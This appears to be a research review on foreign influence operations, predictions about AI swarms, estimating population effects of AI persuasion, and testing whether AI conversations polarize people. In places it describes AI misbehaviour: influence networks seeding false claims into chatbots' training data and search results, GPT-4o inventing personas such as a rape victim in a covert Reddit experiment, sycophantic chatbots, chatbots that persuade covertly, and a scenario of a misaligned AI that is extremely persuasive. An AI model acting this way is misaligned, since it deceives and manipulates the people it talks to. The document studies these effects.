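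Years of exposure to newspapers, radio or television could change votes. People in Ukraine who repeatedly watched Russian-backed television appeared more likely to vote for pro-Russian candidates, and Taiwanese viewers of Chinese-backed channels appeared more likely to vote for candidates China endorsed. In Taiwan, the effect reversed among people who already disliked China or associated the channel with the Chinese government. Several studies also found that propaganda increased political violence where there was already conflict or unrest.

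These results are not evidence about fake accounts. The mass media studies in the review cover between four and thirty years of exposure, often to a channel that people had chosen to watch. The average American in the 2016 study had a few Russian posts a day among well over a hundred other political ones. The review also counts media that openly support one side as influence operations, whereas a covert operation has to hide who is behind it and can lose its audience if someone finds out.

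The social media studies in the review are also varied. Some found short-term changes in political beliefs, hostility to foreigners or doubts about vaccines. One of the clearest results is a modest link between online activity by Germany's far-right AfD party and racially motivated violence, but the AfD is a well-known party that was posting under its own name. Only one of the 82 studies, by Bail and colleagues, looked at a foreign government using social media to sway voters in a democracy. Bateman and colleagues describe it as covering the 2016 election, but its main data are from late 2017.

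### Operations that change the subject

A government can run a huge covert operation without trying to win an argument. The Chinese government pays people to post comments online as if they were ordinary citizens, and many journalists and scholars had assumed these commenters argue with its critics. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) tested this assumption using 43,757 such posts found in leaked emails from one district's propaganda office.

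About 80 percent of the leaked posts were what King and colleagues call cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans, inspirational quotes and praise for revolutionary heroes. Another 14 percent offered uncontroversial praise or suggestions. Almost no posts argued with anyone. When they extended the analysis to likely government commenters in 100 randomly chosen counties, they found argumentative praise or criticism in only about 4 percent of posts. They estimate that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year.

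King and colleagues conclude that the posts aim to distract people from subjects that could lead to protests. They infer this from the posts' content and from their timing, since they came in coordinated bursts, but neither can show whether readers were distracted. The posts are also strong evidence that governments fabricate voices on a very large scale, as false social proof requires. They don't show whether Chinese readers changed their beliefs about each other's opinions.

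Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, did measure an effect on public discussion. They studied Storm-1516, a campaign in which Russian-aligned operators invent stories, pay influencers to spread them and rely on real users to repeat them. Between July 2023 and December 2024, the operators released 11 stories falsely claiming that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife had bought luxuries, including yachts, a Bugatti and Cartier jewelry.

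These details made the stories easy to trace, because hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and a Bugatti together before. For each story, the researchers measured the share of X posts about the couple that contained its keywords, and compared the weeks after its release with the four weeks before. The share was almost zero before release, rose by 7.6 percentage points in the first week, and was only about 1 point above its starting level in the second. The stories' share of Google searches about Zelenskyy rose by 5.3 points in the first week and was still 2.5 points above its starting level in the second.

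The stories also increased talk of corruption in general. In a sample of 40,000 posts that a language model had classified, the share accusing Zelenskyy of corruption went from about 10 percent to 17 percent in the week of a release, then fell back. Averaged over the 18 months, the 11 stories raised this share by roughly one percentage point. Fact-checkers responded to nearly every story, often quickly, but posts debunking the accusations made up only 0.3 percent of the sample.

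Other news about Zelenskyy could have caused some of these rises, but it is unlikely to have coincided with all 11 releases. Fake accounts may also have written some of the posts, but the increase in searches suggests that real people were curious. Warren and colleagues did not measure whether anyone believed the stories. Darren Linvill, one of the researchers, said in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) that the campaign is trying to change what people talk about more than what they think, because politicians may take the talk as a sign of what the public believes.

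At least one story reached a politician when Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to the yacht story while arguing against funding for Ukraine. This shows how an invented story could enter a debate in Congress without first persuading the average voter, but it doesn't show that the story changed anyone's vote on the funding.

### Predictions about AI swarms

In their article on AI swarms, Schroeder and colleagues predict much larger harms than any of these studies found. They argue that human operators made the 2016 campaign slow and expensive, whereas AI-controlled accounts could test millions of variations of a message and spread the ones that work. These predictions are conditional, and the harms are most likely on platforms that reward engagement over authenticity.

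One prediction is that a swarm would increase polarization by learning each community's language and grievances and telling each one a different misleading story, so that the communities could no longer agree on much. Another is that a swarm would create false social proof by promoting one view in many unconnected communities at once, making it look like a majority opinion that crosses party lines. Because the first pathway drives communities apart and the second gives them a false sense of agreement, an operator could use both, but probably not on the same subject. A test would need to specify which one it was meant to detect.

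The predictions about disengagement are more speculative because suspicion of machine-made posts would have to turn into distrust of other users, and then into withdrawal. Schroeder and colleagues add that some operators may want to be caught, since the discovery also spreads confusion, a concern similar to Eady and colleagues' warning about reactions to the 2016 campaign. At the extreme, Schroeder and colleagues imagine swarms spreading so much doubt about courts and electoral commissions that people accept a postponed election.

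There is already some evidence that influence operations can get false claims into chatbots' answers. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that the text ends up in the training data of language models. False claims can also enter a chatbot's answers when it searches the web. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of their answers on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a similar case from the 2026 US midterms, in which Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about a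 Senate candidate. These examples don't show how readers responded to the answers.

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists have used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. DiResta observes that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that questions remain about whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

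The table below grades the field evidence on covert social media campaigns and sets it beside the predictions.

| Outcome | Field evidence | Grade | Prediction for AI swarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude change | Eady and colleagues and Bail and colleagues found no detectable effect | Tested twice; large effects unlikely in the groups studied, small ones possible | People adopt views that seem popular |
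| Polarization | Bail and colleagues found no detectable change in dislike of the other party; Eady and colleagues found none in the perceived distance between candidates | Tested, but weakly | Tailored stories keep communities apart |
| False social proof | King and colleagues estimate 448 million fabricated posts a year | Tactic documented; effect on perceived norms not measured | One view seems to have majority support everywhere |
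| Disengagement | Bail and colleagues found no detectable change in the number of political accounts people followed | Barely tested; trust not measured | Distrust drives people out of public discussion |
| Public attention | Warren and colleagues found more posts and searches about invented stories | Documented for one campaign; mostly gone within weeks | Constant activity gradually shifts what communities discuss |

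### Do operations do little, or did researchers look for the wrong effects?

The simplest explanation for the null results is that covert social media campaigns do very little. This fits research on ordinary campaigning. Eady and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which targeted issue advertisements moved policy views by about 0.01 standard deviations. If well-funded American campaigns struggle to change American minds, foreigners running fake accounts probably don't do much better. The 2016 influence campaign also had few chances to change minds, because most of its posts went to a small group who already agreed with it.

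The other explanation is that operations do have effects, but researchers compared the wrong people or measured the wrong outcomes. Warren and colleagues make both criticisms. A person can hear an invented story from a friend or a politician without ever seeing the original post, and researchers who measure only direct exposure would count her as unexposed. For example, if a campaign moves direct readers by four points and everyone else by three, comparing the two groups shows an effect of one point. And if a campaign aims to make politicians think that voters care about a subject, it may not need to change the voters' opinions.

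I think the first explanation is more likely to be right about attitude change, at least for campaigns like the one in 2016. The estimates were close to zero, and there is a good explanation for why. The null results are hardly evidence either way about perceived norms and trust, since neither Twitter study measured them. No result could rule out the second explanation, because whenever a study finds nothing, someone can propose another harm that it didn't measure. Warren and colleagues avoid this problem by naming an outcome and showing that it changed, but a week of extra talk about a yacht doesn't establish a harm to democracy.

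It is also unclear how far the null results apply to AI. Better models could fix some of the 2016 campaign's problems, such as clumsy posts and poor targeting. But they would not necessarily reduce the competition for attention, because news organizations and politicians would still be posting and could use the same models.

One way to tell the two explanations apart is to repeat the exposure studies with more people and add questions about trust, turnout and other people's opinions. If operations do little, their effects on these outcomes should also be close to zero. But even a randomized comparison of two equal groups would need about 6,300 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations.

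Measuring indirect effects requires a different comparison. Researchers could survey a new random sample of the public every day while a campaign like Storm-1516 is running, and compare the answers just before and just after each story appears. They would ask people what they think of Zelenskyy and how many of their fellow citizens they believe want to cut aid to Ukraine. If online discussion jumps after each release but neither answer changes, that would support the view that operations do little. If people's own opinions stay the same but their estimates of others' opinions shift, the earlier studies measured the wrong effect.

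Even daily surveys would not isolate the damage Eady and colleagues warn about, which may build up over years of news coverage. To isolate it, researchers could randomly assign people to read an accurate report of a foreign campaign, a report that exaggerated the campaign's success, or an unrelated article, and then ask how much they trust the election result. If the exaggerated report lowered trust and the accurate one did not, much of the harm would come from overstating what the campaign had achieved.

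## Estimating a population effect from an individual one

A laboratory attitude shift describes the people who had the conversation. An estimate for a whole population also has to count the people who never had it, and allow for the effect fading. The simplest method multiplies four numbers:

*average shift = share reached × share of those who engage × effect on those who engage × share of the effect that lasts*

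Suppose a campaign uses a chatbot to argue against a new tax in a city of one million adults. Its invitations reach 30,000 of them (3 percent), and 6,000 of those (one in five) have a conversation with the chatbot. Their support for the tax falls by an average of 5 points on a 100-point scale, and 2 points of that drop (40 percent) remain a month later. Averaged over all one million adults, the remaining drop is 0.012 points (6,000 × 2 ÷ 1,000,000).

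Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) make a similar calculation in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They use an older idea from political science, that voters must receive a message before they can accept it. Most persuasion studies measure only acceptance. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same criticism of research on advertising, misinformation and AI propaganda.

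### Which term matters most

Doubling any of the four terms doubles the result, so the terms that vary most in practice affect it most. Each row below changes one term and leaves the others at their starting values.

| Term | Low | Start | High | Average shift, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share reached | 0.3% | 3% | 63% | 0.001 to 0.25 points |
| Share who engage | 0.9% | 20% | 100% | 0.0005 to 0.06 points |
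| Effect on those who engage | 2 points | 5 points | 16 points | 0.005 to 0.04 points |
| Share that lasts | 10% | 40% | 100% | 0.003 to 0.03 points |

The low values for reach and persistence are guesses, but most of the others come from studies. The high value for reach is that of the Russian posts on Twitter in 2016. Two points is a typical shift in support for a presidential candidate, and 16 is the estimate for a model with all the most persuasive settings. For persistence, Linch cites an experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 cut belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent, and the reduction remained two months later.

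The 0.9 percent figure comes from an advertisement that Chen and colleagues ran on Meta's platforms, offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages. The researchers estimate that if half of all American adults saw the advertisement and responded at the same rate, it would produce 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people. Those 57,000 people are about 0.02 percent of American adults.

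Reach and engagement vary far more than the other two terms, and a persuasion test measures neither. Engagement also tends to fall as reach grows, since it is easier to show a post to millions of people than to get them to read it.

The share of the effect that lasts depends on the survey questions used. In the same study, a chatbot raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 points (38 percent) remained after five weeks. On an index that averaged three immigration questions, each with a five-point scale, 57 percent of the effect remained.

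### People who influence others

So far, the calculation assumes that nobody repeats what the chatbot told them. If people do pass it on, a fifth term can account for it:

*average shift = result of the four terms × 1 / (1 − R)*

*R* is the total shift a person causes in everyone she talks to, per point of her own shift. If she talks to four people and each moves a tenth as far as she did, *R* is 0.4. If each person who shifts passes it on at the same rate, the total is 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.67 times the original effect. In the example, this raises the average shift from 0.012 points to 0.02. With an *R* of 0.9, the average shift would rise tenfold, to 0.12. If *R* reached 1, the sum would have no limit, and the idea would keep spreading until there were no new people left to persuade.

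An ordinary persuasion test can't estimate R, because each participant takes part alone. The nearest evidence comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Both versions of the model changed beliefs substantially. But when participants wrote mock social media posts, the model that argued against the theory had a large positive effect on what they wrote, while the model that argued for it had little effect. People can apparently come to believe a conspiracy theory more without becoming keener to spread it, in which case R would be close to zero. However, mock posts may be a poor guide to what people tell their friends.

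R also differs from person to person. A campaign that persuaded 50 legislators in a country of 50 million would have a reach of almost zero, so its calculated effect would also be close to zero unless the legislators' R was very large.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that the people who engage are like the people in the experiment. Suppose that half of a laboratory sample already agrees with the chatbot and moves by 1 point, while the other half disagrees and moves by 9, for an average of 5. Outside the laboratory, people choose what to read, and if nine in ten of those who engage already agree, the average falls to 1.8 points. The population effect falls from 0.012 points to about 0.004, even though the model is just as persuasive. The audience for the Russian posts of 2016 was also self-selected in this way.

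Competing messages reduce the effect further. In the conspiracy experiments, later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. A campaign's opponents can also use the same models, and if two equally persuasive chatbots reach the same voters, their effects may largely cancel out. Even without opponents, the campaign's gain may be smaller than the measured effect, because AI conversations may replace other forms of persuasion. If an AI conversation worth 14 points replaces a canvasser's visit worth 7, the campaign gains only 7 points.

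Effects may also be smaller outside experiments because people are less attentive when researchers aren't paying them or telling them to concentrate. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals what share of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14 percent, and answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent. If the median also applied to the chatbot in the example, the average shift would be below 0.002 points.

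This discount affects a widely cited estimate of what AI persuasion costs. Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48–$74 with a chatbot and $100 with conventional advertising. For the advertisements, they used the lowest expert answer, which leaves 1 percent of the effect, but they applied no discount to the chatbot. With the median answer, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. They acknowledge that the chatbot figure may be too optimistic, partly because the paid survey participants engaged with the chatbot more than people who came through Meta did.

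Some effects don't pass through attitudes. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The assistant generally told them to spend less. Its advice changed how their expectations about inflation translated into planned and actual spending, but their understanding of economics and their explanations for inflation stayed much the same. A calculation that starts from a change of opinion would miss most of this effect, and much of what happened in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, where effects on attitudes did not predict effects on behavior.

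### Where is the AI persuasion?

Models now beat expert human persuaders in experiments, but nobody has seen them change an election. In January 2024, Bateman and Jackson had already suggested in *Key Takeaways From Countering Disinformation Effectively* that generative AI might not transform disinformation, because the realism and personalization it can add to false content aren't necessarily what changes people's beliefs.

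Simon made a related argument in September 2026. He thinks AI has made persuasion cheap, at least in theory, but that it is still hard to get people's attention (the first two terms of the calculation) and to change an established view (the third). He expects these obstacles to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. They would also limit good uses, such as talking people out of conspiracy theories or helping them quit smoking.

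Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argued that strong persuasion in studies has not led to similar persuasion in the real world. He calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer their attention, whereas a real canvasser has to win it at the door. They also probably don't hold their views very strongly, and they treat the model as a trusted source.

Much of his evidence comes from the 2026 US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that. He reasons that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

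Some campaigns also used chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes one such campaign, run by Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia. These chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. But according to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more.

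He also points to the five influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject. None scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, and many used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else replied.

The texting figures are the most useful evidence here because they measure engagement directly. The polling argument is weak because a polling error has many possible causes, Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and an advertisement made with AI's help is different from a conversation with a persuasive model. The OpenAI report describes operations that the company had caught, which may not be typical. The Breakout Scale measures how far a campaign spreads, not whether it changes minds.

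Nine days after Tadepalli's essay, Kalla (2026) published a better test, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points.

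Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The experiment supports this for the kind of persuasion it tested, but it doesn't show that the hidden arguments were weak. A chatbot that can argue only when an economic policy comes up may get few chances, and it might do better on a subject people ask about every day.

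### Could a real effect go unnoticed?

One reply to Tadepalli is that failing to detect an effect is weak evidence against it. The calculation supports this. Suppose a campaign texted every voter in the country, 1.7 percent of them replied, and the chatbot moved those people by 14 points, as the models did against expert persuaders. If 40 percent of the effect lasted, average opinion among all voters would shift by about 0.1 points. If opinions had a standard deviation of 30 points, a randomized comparison would need roughly 1.4 million people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that shift. It would not show up in polls that were wrong by four points.

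Effects that build up over time are also hard to detect. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Persuasion* that the effect of one short article or video could last up to a week. But they concluded that detecting the combined effect of several exposures to partisan media would require an unrealistic number of participants.

A small average effect can also be consistent with a strong effect on a few people. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric that assigns blame, uses the change in a population's donations to estimate the share of exposed people who were persuaded. The same change in donations implies a persuasion rate of 0.94 percent if the rhetoric reached everyone who could have encountered it, and about 9.5 percent if it reached only a tenth of them.

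This reply is a better defense of the laboratory results than of the fears about them. An effect of 0.1 points might well go unnoticed, but an AI campaign that shifted national opinion by five or ten points would be hard to miss, and nobody has found one.

Another reply is that low reach may not last. As Hackenburg and colleagues note, hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, including about politics. Nobody has to coax these users into a conversation. Whoever controlled a popular chatbot could therefore skip the two steps at which most campaigns fail.

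Kalla's experimental results are less reassuring when scaled to a population. Suppose 40 percent of a country's adults used a chatbot that secretly favored one side of an issue, and half of those users started on the other side. If the chatbot moved that half by 1 percentage point, support across the country would change by 0.2 points, or 20,000 people in a country of ten million adults. That is about nine times the share in the Meta estimate. Hidden persuasion could even have a larger average effect than open persuasion. If fewer than about one user in 21 agrees to an open conversation that moves people by 21 points, its average effect is smaller than that of a hidden campaign that moves users by 1 point.

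An ordinary influence operation doesn't control a popular chatbot, so this reply applies mainly to AI companies, governments that can put pressure on them and the models themselves. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an extreme version of the last case, in which an AI targets a person, her close allies and everything she sees on social media, so that she may be unable to avoid it even if she tries. Such a system would raise reach, engagement and R all together, and leave few competing messages. But this is a prediction about future systems, and the midterms provide no evidence for or against it.

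There is also some evidence that laboratories underestimate what models can do. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o on arguments in the style of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In OpenAI's test, paid raters judged the model's arguments better than about 78 percent of human ones. When researchers from Zurich secretly ran accounts on the forum, the model did better than 98 percent of real users. It invented identities for these accounts, including a rape victim and a trauma counselor, which few approved experiments would allow. But readers of that forum have already agreed to listen, so the result is weak evidence about reach. Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible real-world effects and rates current AI as somewhere between an average person and an average professional in persuasiveness.

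The last reply is that a small shift can decide a close contest. In an election with a million voters, the Meta estimate of 0.022 percent would mean 220 people switching sides. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin would change by 440, enough to overturn a result decided by 400. This is possible, but the estimate concerns support for a tuition policy, and support for candidates is harder to move. An operator would also have to guess which contest would be that close. Other small influences, such as the weather or a few more volunteers, could also decide such a contest.

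Even after the replies, Tadepalli and Simon's argument holds for campaigns that have to find their own audience, because those campaigns lose most people before the model's skill matters. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot that people already use and trust. The only field experiment in that setting found a small effect per person, which could add up across many users.

### The case for testing individuals

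Individual tests are still useful for threats that work by persuading people. If the effect on those who engage is zero, the population effect is zero, however many people the campaign reaches. This doesn't hold for operations that distract people or fake a majority, which can succeed without persuading anyone.

The effect per person is also the term a developer can measure before releasing a model, whereas reach depends mostly on platforms, budgets and habits. A developer can run the same conversation test on every new model, but Kalla's experiment took eight weeks for one chatbot and one policy.

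Repeated tests are informative even when nobody knows the other terms. If one model moves people by 5 points and its successor by 10, the successor's population effect would be twice as large, as long as reach and the other terms stay the same. But a model that argues better may also keep more people talking, in which case the effect would more than double.

An individual test can also show when a threat becomes possible. Suppose officials would worry about a campaign that shifted average opinion by half a point. If 20 percent of the people reached engage, the effect on them is 5 points and 40 percent of that effect lasts, a campaign that reached every adult would shift average opinion by only 0.4 points, so it would fall short unless people passed the message on. With a 16-point effect, the campaign would need to reach 39 percent of adults to shift average opinion by half a point. A test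 on a few thousand volunteers could detect the increase from 5 to 16 points before anyone used the model in a campaign.

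## Testing for polarization

The calculation in the last section averages everyone's shift, so movements in opposite directions cancel out. To detect polarization, a test has to score groups separately and compare the results.

Suppose two groups of equal size give a policy average ratings of 40 and 60 on a 100-point scale. One message argues for the policy and raises both averages by 5 points. A second message tells each group that the other is trying to cheat it, and the averages move to 35 and 65.

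| | Start | After the ordinary argument | After the divisive message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower group | 40 | 45 | 35 |
| Higher group | 60 | 65 | 65 |
| Average of everyone | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| Gap between the groups | 20 | 20 | 30 |

The ordinary argument scores 5 points on average shift, and the divisive message scores 0. If the score is the change in the gap between the groups, the divisive message ranks higher, with 10 points to the ordinary argument's 0. Some tests instead measure movement toward whichever side the model argues for. The two messages tie at 5 points on such a test if the model argued against the policy with the lower group and for it with the higher one, because each group moved 5 points in the direction the model argued.

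### Measuring the gap, the spread and the dislike

The gap is the difference between the two groups' averages. As with an average shift, measuring the effect of a conversation requires a control group:

*change in gap = effect on the higher group − effect on the lower group*

For the divisive message, that is 5 − (−5), or 10 points. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, use this formula after sorting people by which way they lean before the conversation. Other researchers sort them by party.

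Each of the two effects is estimated from only half of the participants, so the change in the gap has about twice the standard error of the average shift, and detecting a 5-point change in the gap takes about four times as many people as detecting a 5-point average shift. The divisive message's effect is no harder to detect than the ordinary argument's, though, because the divisive message changes the gap by 10 points.

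The usual score for the spread of opinion is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance:

*spread = √(Σ(x − m)² / n)*

Here *x* is each person's rating, *m* is the average rating and *n* is the number of people. The spread can fall while the gap between the groups grows. Suppose the two groups' averages are 20 points apart and the ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 20, which makes the standard deviation for everyone about 22. If a campaign then moves everyone in one group to 35 and everyone in the other to 65, the gap grows to 30 but the overall standard deviation falls to 15. A researcher who looked only at the spread would report less polarization in a population that had split into two uniform groups.

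Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate how warmly they feel toward each party from 0 to 100:

*affective polarization = warmth toward own party − warmth toward the other party*

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) found that American partisans rated their own party an average of 47.5 points higher than the other party before the experiment began. This gap can shrink because people warm to the other party or cool toward their own, so researchers need to report both ratings. Researchers also ask about behavior. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), for example, includes an item on whether people would want to stop seeing a friend who turned out to support the other party.

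### What existing data could already show

Hackenburg and colleagues collected attitude ratings in their 2025 experiments, along with party affiliation, which they used to personalize some of the models' arguments. They have published their replication materials, so someone could recalculate the effects by participants' initial attitudes and, where available, by party.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of the result. Conversations moved participants by 9.4 points on average, and moved those who disagreed at the start by 15.2 points. If half of the participants disagreed at the start, the other half must have moved by about 3.6 points. Hearing the same case would then have narrowed the gap between the two halves by more than 11 points. But if each half had heard only arguments for its own side, and had moved 3.6 points further in that direction, the gap would have widened by about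 7 points. A reanalysis could replace the assumed even split with the real figure.

The second experiment in the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues is less useful for testing polarization because the models always argued against the participant's view, so the most persuasive model also does the most to reduce division. After subtracting the changes in the control group, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over about 26 percent of opponents and 12 percent of supporters, which would bring the two camps roughly 38 points closer. Chen and colleagues suggest polarization as a subject for future benchmarks.

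Some studies report only half of the data required to calculate a gap score. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the 2024 election experiment by Lin and colleagues, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. It does not report how far the same model moved likely Harris voters.

Google DeepMind's belief-strengthening score comes closer to measuring polarization because it counts people who move further in the direction they already leaned, but it doesn't measure what happens to the other side. The ordinary argument in the example would count as strengthening the higher group's beliefs, even though the gap between the groups stays at 20.

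### Do conversations with AI push opinions apart?

One reason to expect this is sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this in March 2026 with 1,510 Americans and 30 kinds of decision, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding or went straight to the decision.

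The chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised favored the participant's initial leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between the two camps by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap in the control group. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the gap would widen. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more supportive, the share of favorable considerations rose to 77 percent, and the gap neither narrowed nor widened.

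Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a flattering chatbot mentions things people have overlooked, and someone leaning one way has mostly overlooked reasons to go the other way. The explanation may apply less to politics, where people have often heard the other side's case, and few of the 30 decisions were political.

The evidence on political opinions is mixed. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, disagreeable chatbots did the opposite, and people preferred the sycophantic ones. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, however, standard models had no effect in that study. In another experiment, with 1,968 people, GPT-4 had the effect described in the paper's title, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political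 Attitudes*.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) studied ordinary political discussion. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models about policy proposals or, in the control group, about travel. The models had no instruction to persuade. After the policy conversations, the gap between Democrats and Republicans grew by 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which is indistinguishable from zero.

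The researchers compared this with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the same proposals in small groups. Those polls had narrowed the partisan gap by 0.31 points. The chatbot conversations lasted only about ten minutes, so the comparison doesn't show that AI is a worse discussion partner.

AI can also help groups of people agree. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" collects a group's written opinions, drafts statements that members are likely to endorse, and revises the statements after members critique them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that the process left groups less divided than before. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), which describes a study of the system with 5,734 UK residents, adds that views converged more than in discussions without a mediator.

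AI-written text may affect polarization differently from conversation. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analyzed millions of comments from Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT. They scored each comment by how closely its vocabulary matched that of liberal or conservative speeches in Congress. After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The change was large enough to move a typical user into the most extreme 30 percent of their own side. Comments also became less toxic and less hostile.

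Wang and colleagues attribute the growing distance to comments probably written with AI, which tended to echo the posts they answered. Most of this echoing reinforced people on the same side, so the two sides' comments moved apart. But the study is observational, and it measures what people posted, which may differ from what they believed. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT to polish a reply may post a more partisan comment even though their views haven't changed.

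### Conversations that reduce dislike

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot that plays a typical supporter of the other party makes people dislike that party less. In one of its five studies, Democrats spent ten minutes learning a simulated Republican's views on the environment, debating cats and dogs with a chatbot, or playing Space Invaders. Afterward, those who had talked to the simulated Republican rated Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 in the other two groups.

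A later study with 1,104 Democrats found a rise of nearly 10 points right after a five-minute conversation, but only about 1 point remained a week later. The conversations also had some effect on behavior. In a study of both parties, 67 percent of people who had talked to the simulated opponent chose to talk to a real one rather than spend three minutes reflecting on their own death, compared with 61 percent of the control group.

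Kim and colleagues looked at what makes such conversations work. They had 1,983 participants discuss a political issue of their choice with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The baseline was a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed. Compared with that, a chatbot from the other party that agreed reduced affective polarization by 5.3 points. A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, mostly because participants felt less warmly toward their own party. Participants' positions on the issue did not measurably change, so a test that measured only issue positions would have missed both effects. The effects on affective polarization were gone a month later.

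Every participant had a political conversation, so part of the difference could come from the agreeable chatbot making people more polarized. A control group that had a neutral chat would have shown whether it did.

In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 527 people argued about politics with a chatbot or wrote an essay alone. Overall, the chatbot reduced affective polarization no more than the essay did, but only 58 people wrote essays, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The chatbot worked better when people argued for their own side and it supplied the opposing case than when they had to argue against their own side.

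These experiments provide little evidence that ordinary conversations with AI polarize people, and good evidence that some can briefly reduce polarization. They provide much less evidence about deliberate misuse, because none of them tested a model instructed to turn people against each other, as one used in an influence operation might be. The sycophantic chatbots came closest, but agreeing with someone about taxes is different from telling her that the other party despises her.

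A direct test could use two groups with a real disagreement, such as drivers and cyclists in the same city. Researchers would randomly assign members of both groups to a neutral chat, a one-sided argument about a new bicycle lane, or a conversation in which the model tells each side an unflattering story about the other. They would then measure opinions of the lane and warmth toward both groups, immediately and a month later. The stories would have to be mild, and the researchers would have to correct them after the final survey, so the test would probably understate what an operator without such limits could do.

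### How the results can mislead

**Ceiling and floor effects** occur when people start so close to the end of a scale that they have little room to move. If two groups begin at 5 and 95 on a 0–100 scale, a message that would otherwise push each group 10 points outward can widen the gap by only 10 points instead of 20. Measures of dislike have the same problem. The Democrats who debated cats and dogs rated Republicans at 17 on average, and many people in such studies answer 0, so a thermometer can record little further hostility.

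The ends of a scale can also create false evidence of *less* polarization. If a conversation merely makes people answer more carelessly, answers near the ends can move only toward the middle, so the groups appear closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann found signs of this in the three tasks that offered only two choices. When they used participants' certainty about which option was better instead of their choices, the estimated narrowing fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations. The other tasks showed no such pattern, and the chatbot also made answers more accurate, which carelessness would not do.

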